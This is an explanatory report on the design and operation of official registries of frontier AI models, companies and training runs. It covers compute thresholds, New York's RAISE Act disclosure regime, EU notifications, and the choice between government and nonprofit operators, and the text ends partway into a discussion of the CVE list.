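# Who should run official registries of frontier AI models and large training runs

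## What registries of AI models and training runs record

A registry is an official record of who has built or is building something, with fixed rules about what people must enter and when. Governments keep registries of companies, ships, medicines and radioactive sources. In the European Union, firms that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) treats company registration as the basic case. A firm must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that anyone with a claim against it, including the state, knows whom to sue. Governments have begun to require something similar of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Which companies and models the rules cover depends on a few technical terms and one calculation.

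### Weights, training runs and frontier models

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights (or parameters), and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes a weight as a number that is adjusted in training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this trillions of times.

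A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes a model's weights. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a run on a large amount of text. Later runs start from the pre-trained weights. They include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights are adjusted based on the score for each attempt.

The unit for measuring all this is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers held in a computer. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the EU AI Act's definition, which covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually hold fractions. (FLOPS with a capital S often means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. The laws count the total.)

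A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability. Because "near the limit" is hard to enforce, legislators have mostly used the amount of training computation instead. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its threshold is ten times lower. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation passes 10^25 FLOP.

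### Estimating the size of a training run

The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in training.

The 6 is the number of operations training requires per weight, per token. In the forward pass, the model makes its guess by multiplying the weight by an intermediate value and adding the product to a running sum, which is two operations. The computer then works backwards from the error. It uses one multiplication and one addition to find how much the weight contributed to the error, and another of each to pass the error signal back to the previous layer, which brings the total to six. The formula ignores some smaller computations, such as relating tokens to one another across a long text, but for large models these rarely change the total much.

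In a "dense" model, every weight takes part in processing every token, so N is the model's total number of weights. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so using the total for N would overstate the computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for dense models only.

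Suppose that Developer A trains a model, M, which uses 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) weights per token, on 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) tokens. Then

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

M is above the EU threshold and well below that of New York and California.

The European Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. One of its worked examples assumes an H100 chip running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, M would take about 10 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for six weeks. This method is useful to a registry because the owner of a data centre can count chip-hours without seeing the model, and so can check a developer's figure.

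### How the laws count later training

Some months later, Developer A trains M further with reinforcement learning, using another 9 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as the original run. This brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over the American threshold if the later training counts.

Computation used for reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold in all three jurisdictions. California and New York add up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. M crosses 10^26 about nine-tenths of the way through its reinforcement learning. Developer A may become a frontier developer much earlier, though, because both laws define one as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used *or intends to use* the necessary computation. A became one on the first day of pre-training if it had already planned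 the reinforcement learning, and otherwise when it decided to do it. An outsider would have trouble telling when A made that decision.

In the EU, the reinforcement learning only adds to a total that had already passed the threshold. The European Commission expects a developer to estimate its cumulative computation before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is over 10^25. The total generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a separate "reward model" to score the main model's attempts.

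These details matter most near a threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in a developer's estimate. For M's final total, that margin gives a range of about 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. The definitions in the two state laws set no margin, so M's status under them could depend on how its developer counts compute.

It is harder to tell who must register when a second company does part of the training. Suppose A publishes M's weights after pre-training and Developer B carries out the reinforcement learning. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For M a third is 6 × 10^24, and B is far past it. The American texts are less clear. M's total still includes the original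 run, so M becomes a frontier model. Yet A used only 1.8 × 10^25 and B only 9 × 10^25, and on a literal reading neither company has itself used enough to be a frontier developer. A regulator might well add the two together, but until one does, a frontier model could exist with nobody clearly obliged to register.

### Why computation serves as the trigger, and what it misses

Training computation has a practical advantage over measures of capability because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability can't be tested until there is a model to test. California's law directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of the operations used in training meets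 these criteria fairly well. The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but keeps it as the most suitable approach at present.

Compute thresholds can err in both directions. A large computation can produce a narrow model. One of the Commission's examples is a chess-playing model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models but does not qualify as one. Capable models that fall below the threshold are a more serious problem for a registry. LexisNexis' *EU Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names three developments that undermine compute thresholds: gains in efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning. More efficient methods produce the same capability with fewer operations. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the EU's count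 excludes the computation used to train the large one. The small model could therefore have much of the large one's ability while its own total stayed under 10^25. Reinforcement learning is counted, but it can add much capability with little computation, and it often happens after the developer has filed. None of the totals includes the computation a model uses to answer users, though models often do better on hard problems when they use more of it.

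A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the EU figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. It added that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the threshold in its summary of that summer's amendments to the Act.

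Under EU law, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set among the criteria for designation. Because thresholds will change, a registry does better to record the actual compute total and the method used to calculate it than only whether a model exceeds the threshold. EU notifications already require both, with the total given to two significant figures.

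### Four kinds of register

People who call for "a registry of frontier AI" may have any of four quite different records in mind.

| Register of | What an official can learn from it | What it would hold on Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Who is building frontier models, who owns them and whom to contact | Legal name, addresses, owners, a named contact |
| Models | Which models exist, what they are like and who is responsible for them | M, its size, its training total, its test results |
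| Training runs | What is under way before a finished model exists | Pre-training of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP; later reinforcement learning of 9 × 10^25 |
| Computing sites or chips | Where a run of this size could take place and who controls the hardware | The data centre, its owner, its 10,000 chips |

New York's register lists companies. The EU's notifications concern models but can arrive before training starts, so they partly record training runs too. McKernon and colleagues propose a register of models, which developers would have to enter before public deployment. They want it to be minimal and to rely mostly on information that developers already have: the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, a general description of its architecture and hardware, its security measures, and the results of any tests. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year, and could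 group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable.

The choice among these records determines what a government can miss. If the duty to register begins at deployment, Developer A can use M internally indefinitely without filing anything. A register of training runs would cover M, but only if A reported the run honestly. A register of computing sites could help a government notice 10,000 busy chips whose owner had reported no run. The more revealing records are also more sensitive. A list of company names is harmless to publish, but competitors would want to know the date and size of a planned training run, and the location of the chips may interest a foreign intelligence service. A body that can adequately keep a list of companies may therefore be a poor choice to keep the other records.

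### The jobs involved, and who might do them

Whichever record a government chooses, somebody must decide who has to register, which in practice means setting and revising the threshold. Somebody must also issue identifiers, unique codes that each name one registered thing and are never reused, and decide whether M keeps its code after reinforcement learning. A body that issues such codes, or authorises others to, is called a numbering authority. Somebody must store the entries and check them, for instance by comparing A's stated total with the chip-hours its cloud provider billed. Some entries will be confidential, so somebody must decide who may read them.

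The last job is to penalise those who fail to file or file falsely. Fines are the obvious means, but buyers, cloud providers and others can also penalise unregistered developers by refusing to deal with them. McKernon and colleagues would rely first on this kind of pressure, by requiring third parties to use only registered models, and then on fines.

One body need not do all six jobs. Under the New York State Senate's text, an office in the Department of Financial Services keeps the list and fines companies that do not file, while the attorney general handles other breaches. The EU concentrates the work in the Commission, which can amend the threshold and receives the notifications. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has also been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their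 providers. The jobs also require different strengths. Only a body with legal authority can compel a company to file, but issuing numbers and maintaining a database take competence and steady funding, which a private organisation may have more of than a ministry.

The operator runs the registry from day to day, and the overseer sets the operator's rules and can correct or replace it. The plausible operators are a government agency, an independent nonprofit, an industry consortium and an international organisation. To do the work well, an operator would have to give each registered model or training run one stable identifier that others actually use, and get developers to file entries and keep them current. It would also have to protect confidential entries while letting the right officials read them, and resist capture, meaning control by the companies it is supposed to watch or by politicians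 who want it for other ends. McKernon and colleagues favour national governments, with as little outsourcing to third parties as possible.

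## A government agency as operator

The fullest argument for a government-run registry comes from a small, overlapping group. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that countries set up national registries and that a federal agency run the one in the United States. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar a former justice of the California Supreme Court and Tim O'Reilly a technology publisher. Hadfield also co-wrote the design by McKernon and colleagues, on which the other two collaborated, and she restated the case in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). These are successive versions of one argument, so their agreement adds little weight. But New York, the EU and, for a time, the US federal government have each built part of what the group wanted, so the argument can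 now be compared with practice.

### Why the state should be able to see frontier models

Hadfield starts from the claim that a government cannot regulate what it cannot see. She borrows the word "legibility" from James Scott, who used it for a state's ability to identify the people, land and firms it governs. Rulers used land records to determine who owed tax, and official surnames to keep track of individuals. When states began to register doctors, lawyers and stockbrokers, they also gained the power to punish misconduct by taking the registration away. Registers of products such as cars, pesticides and medical devices came later.

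Frontier models are unusually hard for officials to inspect. A regulator can crash-test a car or take apart a medical device, and patents describe how many older technologies work. AI developers mostly protect their methods as trade secrets, and university researchers cannot afford to reproduce the largest models, so without a registry, officials know little beyond what the companies choose to tell them. The usual alternative is to regulate particular uses, such as software that scores loan applicants, but one general-purpose model may support thousands of uses. Hadfield compares such a model to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it.

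This reasoning leads to an unusual threshold. In 2023 the group wanted registration to begin slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They chose that point because the government's knowledge ended there, and did not claim that danger began at that size. This seems to imply that the threshold should rise as officials become familiar with each generation of models, which is a different reason for revising it from those EU governments and experts have given.

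The developer of a model above the threshold would disclose much the same facts as under McKernon and colleagues' design, along with what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. It would keep the weights and training data, and would not have to run a particular test or meet a safety standard. McKernon and colleagues defend this restraint by arguing that standards and licences work well in mature industries, where people understand the hazards and the remedies. Tests of AI models are not yet that mature, and a government that made today's tests compulsory could end up enforcing poor ones.

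Hadfield and colleagues want government to run the registry partly because only a government can make filing compulsory and punish false entries. Government already enforces related laws that a registry might help with, such as export controls and the ban on biological weapons. For that reason, they named the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security as possible first hosts for the registry. In her discussion of registering AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), Hadfield adds that a private register can bind its members and the people who deal with them under its rules, but cannot settle the rights of outsiders, such as someone harmed by a company that never joined.

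Those reasons establish that a government must require registration, but not quite that it must run the database, since a legislature could order developers to file with a private body and fine those that didn't. The stronger argument for a public operator is that officials who read every developer's entries would come to know the technology. Hadfield hopes that the registry's staff would become the "seed crystal" of whatever regulators prove necessary later. If a contractor read the entries instead, its staff would acquire most of that knowledge. McKernon and colleagues similarly count expertise in government among the four main purposes of a registry. The strength of this argument depends on whether the agency can hire people able to learn from the entries.

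### Buyers' checks and the off-switch

Both versions of the proposal rely more on buyers than on inspectors for enforcement. Businesses that buy AI services would have to confirm that a model's developer had registered it, just as American employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. McKernon and colleagues also cite pharmacies, which face penalties if they dispense controlled drugs without checking that a licensed practitioner wrote the prescription. They warn that relying on inspectors would limit enforcement, as the number of auditors limits what the US tax authority can enforce. The duty would mainly affect phone makers, search engines and software firms, because prosecuting individual users would waste public money. Buyers would have six to twelve months after the registry opened before the duty was enforced.

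A duty on buyers also reaches foreign developers, who may have no office or assets in the country. If no local business may lawfully use an unregistered model, a developer abroad has to register its model to sell to one.

Hadfield also sees in the buyers' duty a way to stop a model quickly. Suppose that Developer A has registered its model M and a hundred companies use it. Another developer then reports, in its own confidential entry, that a similar model has turned out to have a dangerous ability for which A has never tested. The agency suspends M's registration. At the next check the hundred companies find that M is no longer registered, and they must stop using it or break the law. The agency has halted most of M's commercial use without touching A's computers. (The check has to be frequent for this to work, perhaps as often as each request to the model, and that makes technical demands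 on the registry.)

This off-switch does little about A's internal use of M. If A has published the weights, it also cannot retrieve the copies that other people have downloaded, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs such a copy for its own purposes should have to check the register.

The off-switch is also hard to reconcile with the promise that registration will involve no standards. McKernon and colleagues distinguish a registry from a licensing scheme, which determines who may engage in an activity and includes a way to take a product off the market. By that definition, a registration that officials can suspend because a model looks dangerous comes close to a licence, but one without written conditions. Under the narrower 2023 version, a developer would lose its registration for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, which an agency can establish without deciding how safe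 a model ought to be. A legislature that wants the broader power would probably need to define what counts as dangerous and give the developer a hearing.

### New York's register of companies

Hadfield found it "striking" that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI. This was slightly too broad even then, because New York City had kept a public record of its own agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 mayoral order. New York State has since gone much further with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed the amendment that gave the act its final form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

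The operator is an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes its remit as digital safety and technology governance generally, so frontier AI is only part of its work. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) dates the portal's opening to Tuesday 10 November. That gives developers a little over seven weeks to register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

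The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs.

Only "large" frontier developers must file, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue need not file, however much computation it uses. It must still publish a report on each new model it deploys and notify the office of serious safety incidents, because the Act places those duties on every frontier developer. The office might therefore first hear from such a company when it reports an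 incident. The Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI, and Empire AI, a computing consortium in the state.

Suppose Developer A had revenues of $600 million last year and trains M partly from an office in Manhattan. If A planned from the start to take M past 10^26 FLOP, filing before pre-training starts is safest, because developing a frontier model without a current statement is itself the offence. One filing covers A for M and any later model. If A did all its work in other states and offered M to nobody in New York, the Act would not apply to M. Few commercial developers would give up New York's customers, so this gap mainly concerns models that a company keeps for internal use. A company with such a model has often released other models that put it on the register anyway.

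A's statement has to give:

- its legal identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York State;
- its significant owners;
- a first, second and third contact for inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

The rule on owners depends on whether the company's shares trade publicly. A private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are the people or entities who really hold the interest, even if the shares are in another name. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and most such companies have none. If a foreign fund owned 6% of A, A would have to disclose the fund to New York while it was private but could omit it from its next statement after going public. Federal securities law fills most of that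 gap by requiring holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded American company to report their stakes publicly.

A must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if there is a material change to what it reported or if ownership of "the frontier model" changes. The ownership trigger is odd because nothing in the list above requires A to name a model, so the office cannot tell from A's statement that M exists, let alone that A has sold it.

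The department divides the scheme's cost among the registrants in pro rata shares. Section 1428 does not specify the basis for the shares, which could be equal or based on revenue, and the choice matters a great deal to a company with just over $500 million in revenue. Funding from the companies it oversees may also expose an office to their influence. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts' names and details.

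New York's register therefore lists companies, and it does not show how many frontier models exist or whether a large training run is under way. It also does not support the off-switch, because the Act does not require buyers to consult the list, and a buyer who did could not tell whether a missing company was breaking the law or was exempt because its revenues were below $500 million.

The office will also receive information about models through other channels. Under the New York State Senate's full text, large developers must send it, every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their risk assessments. A diligent official could compile a rough register of models from these documents.

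The office could also make a rule requiring each registrant to list its frontier models and the training computation for each, which would bring the scheme quite close to what McKernon and colleagues propose. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 authorises further reporting requirements where the office finds that they would promote safety and transparency. A developer might object in court that the legislature listed the contents of the statement and left models out. The broad wording seems to favour the office, but no court has had to decide the question.

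### What it costs not to file

Section 1428 lets the office fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or fails to correct false information. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing. A full year without filing would cost $365,000. For the smallest company the duty covers, with revenues of $500 million, that is

365,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.073% of annual revenue.

For a company with revenues of $20 billion, a year's fines would be less than 0.002% of that sum. M's pre-training took about 10 million chip-hours, which would cost $20 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, a year's fines would pay for about 18 hours of a six-week run. The developer cannot save money by avoiding the levy, because the office may also charge it for the unpaid assessments.

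Press reports give a much larger figure. Chip Dispatch lists fines of $1 million, and $3 million for repeat offences, for failing to register. Those amounts come from section 1427, which lets the attorney general sue a large developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" required by the Act, or that commits certain other breaches. It is debatable whether this covers a missing disclosure statement. A company that never files has, in ordinary English, failed to transmit a required document, and section 1428 describes its own fine as additional to any other penalty under the Act. But the legislature wrote "filed" in one place and "transmit" in the other, and set a separate penalty for failing to file. Even if section 1427 applies, the amounts are maximums, and the fine depends on how severe the violation is.

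The table compares the most that a company with annual revenues of 500 million dollars or euros could owe for failing to file for a year. It excludes New York's levy.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, daily fine only | $365,000 | 0.073% |
| New York, daily fine plus the attorney general's maximum for a first violation | $1,365,000 | 0.27% |
| EU AI Act, failure to notify | €15 million | 3% |
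| EU data-protection law, for comparison | €20 million | 4% |

McKernon and colleagues recognized that a flat fine can ruin a small team without deterring a large company. They prefer a percentage of turnover, citing the EU's data-protection law as a model, but would also accept a daily fine that varied with the severity and frequency of the breach. They also cite the $2.3 billion that the drug company Pfizer paid in 2009, about 4.6% of its turnover, but this precedent is less apt because Pfizer had promoted medicines for unapproved uses, which is more serious than failing to file a form.

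New York's main leverage is probably the ban on operating without a current statement. A well-known company has lawyers, insurers and corporate customers who would object to its openly breaking the law, whatever the daily fine. An older statute, section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently acting illegally, though it is unclear whether a judge would do so over a disclosure statement. The small size of the fine matters more for a developer that expects to go unnoticed.

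### The European Union's notifications

The EU ties the duty to notify to the model. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition for systemic risk or the day the developer knows that it will. The developer usually knows before the model meets the condition. If developer A adopts a training plan on 1 March that will take model M to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it must notify by 15 March, even if the run does not begin until April. The Act's rationale is that developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they can tell beforehand that a model will cross the threshold.

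A's notification includes the information showing that M will meet the condition and any argument that M is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, M counts as a model with systemic risk and the heavier duties apply. The Commission may also designate a model whose developer did not notify it, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed.

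Article 52 also tells the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no date for the first list and does not specify what an entry should contain beyond identifying the model. A list of bare names could therefore comply as well as one that included developers, dates and training totals. Readers could still use a bare list to check whether a particular model is under the stricter rules, which they cannot do with New York's.

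Notification in the EU comes with many obligations that Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to keep separate from registration. A developer of a listed model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A company unsure of its status therefore has more reason to argue, or to stay quiet, than it would if registration required only information. However, the Commission can act on the developer directly instead of relying on customers for enforcement, using powers it gained in August 2026. The duty to notify began a year earlier, so it carried no fine for its first twelve months. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that is about forty times New York's daily fines.

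The EU keeps a separate database of "high-risk" AI systems, classified by their use in fields such as education, policing and migration, so a frontier model does not belong in it merely because of its size. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a directory of contacts.

### China's filings

China began registering algorithms before New York or the EU required anything similar. According to McKernon and colleagues, writing in 2024, the government announced its registry in 2021 and expanded it in 2022 and 2023. Providers must register algorithms that generate synthetic content or that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They have ten days after launch to submit their name, the algorithm's field of use, and their own assessment of the product.

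The filing requirement depends on influence over the public, regardless of the amount of computation. A company has to file for a small chatbot with many users, but might not have to for a much larger model it uses only for its own research. The timing also differs from the European approach. Companies file after launch, so the filing cannot alert officials to a training run.

China's example also bears on the promise of a registry without standards. Hadfield reports that a 2024 draft security standard for licensing AI models would require a model to answer a set share of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". McKernon and colleagues think the main purpose of China's registry is to manage the effect of generated content on public opinion. A government that keeps a list of AI services and can refuse to admit new ones can use it to control what those services output. The grounds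 on which an agency may refuse or suspend a registration therefore need care, though this is less of a concern in a scheme like New York's, where the office simply receives a statement.

### Federal reporting and its reversal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The requirement lasted a little under fifteen months. Developers had to describe current and planned training, how it was protected from attack, who owned the weights and how they were guarded, and the results of any relevant "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not prescribe which tests to run. In this respect it resembled the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors had proposed three months earlier, though it put no duty on buyers.

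In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule to require these reports every quarter. Companies would have reported large computing clusters and any above-threshold training runs they planned for the following six months. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The episode provides little evidence of how well a federal agency would have done the work. When McKernon and colleagues published their design in September 2024, no existing model had reached the order's threshold.

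A registry that rests on executive authority can easily disappear. Hadfield and colleagues suggested in 2023 that existing laws might allow a start without new legislation. They were right, but a new president could end a registry begun that way with a signature. New York's register is more secure. A future governor could understaff DIGIT or leave the rules unenforced, but removing the duty to file would take an act of the legislature.

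New York's scheme faces a federal threat. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so New York may keep enforcing the RAISE Act unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Some coverage nonetheless describes the order as a ban on enforcing state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

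According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the Great American AI Act proposed in Congress would preempt state laws that regulate AI and authorise $100 million a year for a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill was still a discussion draft in mid-November. The $100 million would be ample for a registry, and the centre would be an obvious candidate to run one. But if Congress preempted the state laws without requiring developers to file with a federal agency, the United States would have a well-funded agency with no registry and could lose its only compulsory register of frontier developers.

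One remedy is for several states and the EU to hold similar records, so that no single election can lead to the loss of them all, though this duplicates work.

### Overlapping filings

The evidence so far suggests that state laws do not conflict over the documents that developers publish, although the White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, so a developer can write each document once. Tech:NYC (2025), which speaks for New York City's technology industry, welcomed the alignment as a step toward reducing the patchwork.

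Registration is an exception to the alignment between the California and New York laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. As long as only one state requires the statement, the extra work is trivial, because it consists of a few names and addresses and a table of shareholders that any company's lawyers already have. Illinois has its own frontier law, Senate Bill 315, which begins to apply in 2027. The burden would grow if many states copied New York's section 1428, although the forms would remain the smallest part of it. Each state could charge its own levy, and a single change of ownership would require a new filing in every state.

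The RAISE Act already lets the office reduce duplicate reporting of safety incidents. The office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as New York's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with New York's by sending the office a copy of the same report. The Act has no similar provision for the disclosure statement, but adding one would not be difficult. McKernon and colleagues suggest mutual recognition, under which registering in one jurisdiction satisfies the requirements of another, and they hope that countries will agree on common fields in the meantime.

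New York and the European Commission would find it harder to recognize each other's filings than New York and Illinois would. The Commission could not accept a filing that names a developer's shareholders in place of one that gives a model's training computation. Governments that keep different kinds of register can share a company's name and identifier but little else.

Agencies can also share information they already hold. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This option makes New York's choice of a financial regulator as host look better. The Department of Financial Services had no particular knowledge of AI, but it had experience licensing companies, charging them for their own supervision and exchanging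 sensitive files with other states.

### Whether an agency can find the staff

McKernon and colleagues concede that a registry may need more resources than a government budget will provide. In New York, Hochul did not announce DIGIT's first full-time employee until 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the portal opened. That employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, and he will be deputy director. His office is to register developers, receive incident reports within 72 hours, read the quarterly risk summaries and write an annual report on the safety of frontier models.

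The state has since added staff outside DIGIT. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) notes that DIGIT remains the separate office in charge of registration and incident reports. According to StateScoop, the new unit will also cover consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, and help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images.

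Staff shortages are common among the states. In a November survey by an association of state chief information officers, cited by StateScoop, 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey was mostly about how states manage their own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about regulators. But a new AI regulator would often recruit from the same small pool of people.

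How much an agency's budget and hiring limits matter depends on the kind of register. Very few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP and also have revenues of more than $500 million, so two or three competent clerks could keep a list of them. The levy can pay their salaries, which largely answers the budget objection. Checking whether a developer has correctly reported a model's training total requires people who know how mixture-of-experts models change the calculation, can ask a cloud provider for the right records, and notice when the records and the calculation do not match. These people earn far more at the companies they would be checking, and civil-service pay scales would still apply even with a levy. The argument that government would learn from running the register is weakest here, because an agency that cannot hire such people will learn little from technical entries.

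New York may soon need more of them. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing power that developers use. The proposal appeared four days before the registration portal opened. McKernon and colleagues insist that a registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but a developer in New York might reasonably doubt this. Supporters can reply that the legislature can regulate AI with or without a registry, and would do it worse without one.

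The audit proposal also offers a way around the hiring problem, and Hadfield herself recommends it. She doubts that governments can match industry's technical knowledge, because most of it is inside the companies. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private firms to work out how developers should achieve it. Each developer would choose a licensed firm and submit to its tests. California is moving in a similar direction. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models. Under this kind of arrangement the agency would still keep the register and the power to penalise, while people outside government did much of the technical checking. The agency would only need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a lenient one, which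 is less than it would need to examine every model itself.

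## An independent nonprofit as operator

A nonprofit would avoid two difficulties that agencies have had, because it can pay engineers whatever its budget allows, without a civil-service scale, and a new president cannot end its work by order. More countries may also accept it. A European developer might hesitate to send details of its training runs to an American department, and an American developer might hesitate to send them to the European Commission, but both could accept a body with directors from several countries. Researchers would probably be more involved too, because a nonprofit can put outsiders on its committees and let them correct public entries without a change in the law.

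An independent nonprofit's main weakness as operator is that it cannot force anyone to file. A company that wants to keep a model secret can ignore the registry, and governments most want to hear from such companies. A statute could solve this by requiring developers to file with a named private body and letting the government fine those that don't. Financial regulators similarly require trading firms to hold a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that private issuers sell. New York could have developers send the RAISE Act's disclosure statements to a nonprofit and keep the existing fines in place. American courts generally let a private body help run a regulatory scheme only if a public agency supervises it, so an agency would still have to oversee the nonprofit.

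Software security offers more than 25 years of evidence on how such a body performs.

### The CVE list of software flaws

In January 1999 two employees of the MITRE Corporation, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, proposed a common list of known software flaws, which became Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The CVE Program's *History* records 321 entries at the start and a public launch that September. Each entry gives one flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a notorious flaw in the logging software Log4j. With these numbers, a software maker, its customers and the firms that sell them security tools can be sure they mean the same flaw.

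MITRE operates the list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. A volunteer board, drawn largely from American software companies, approves the rules.

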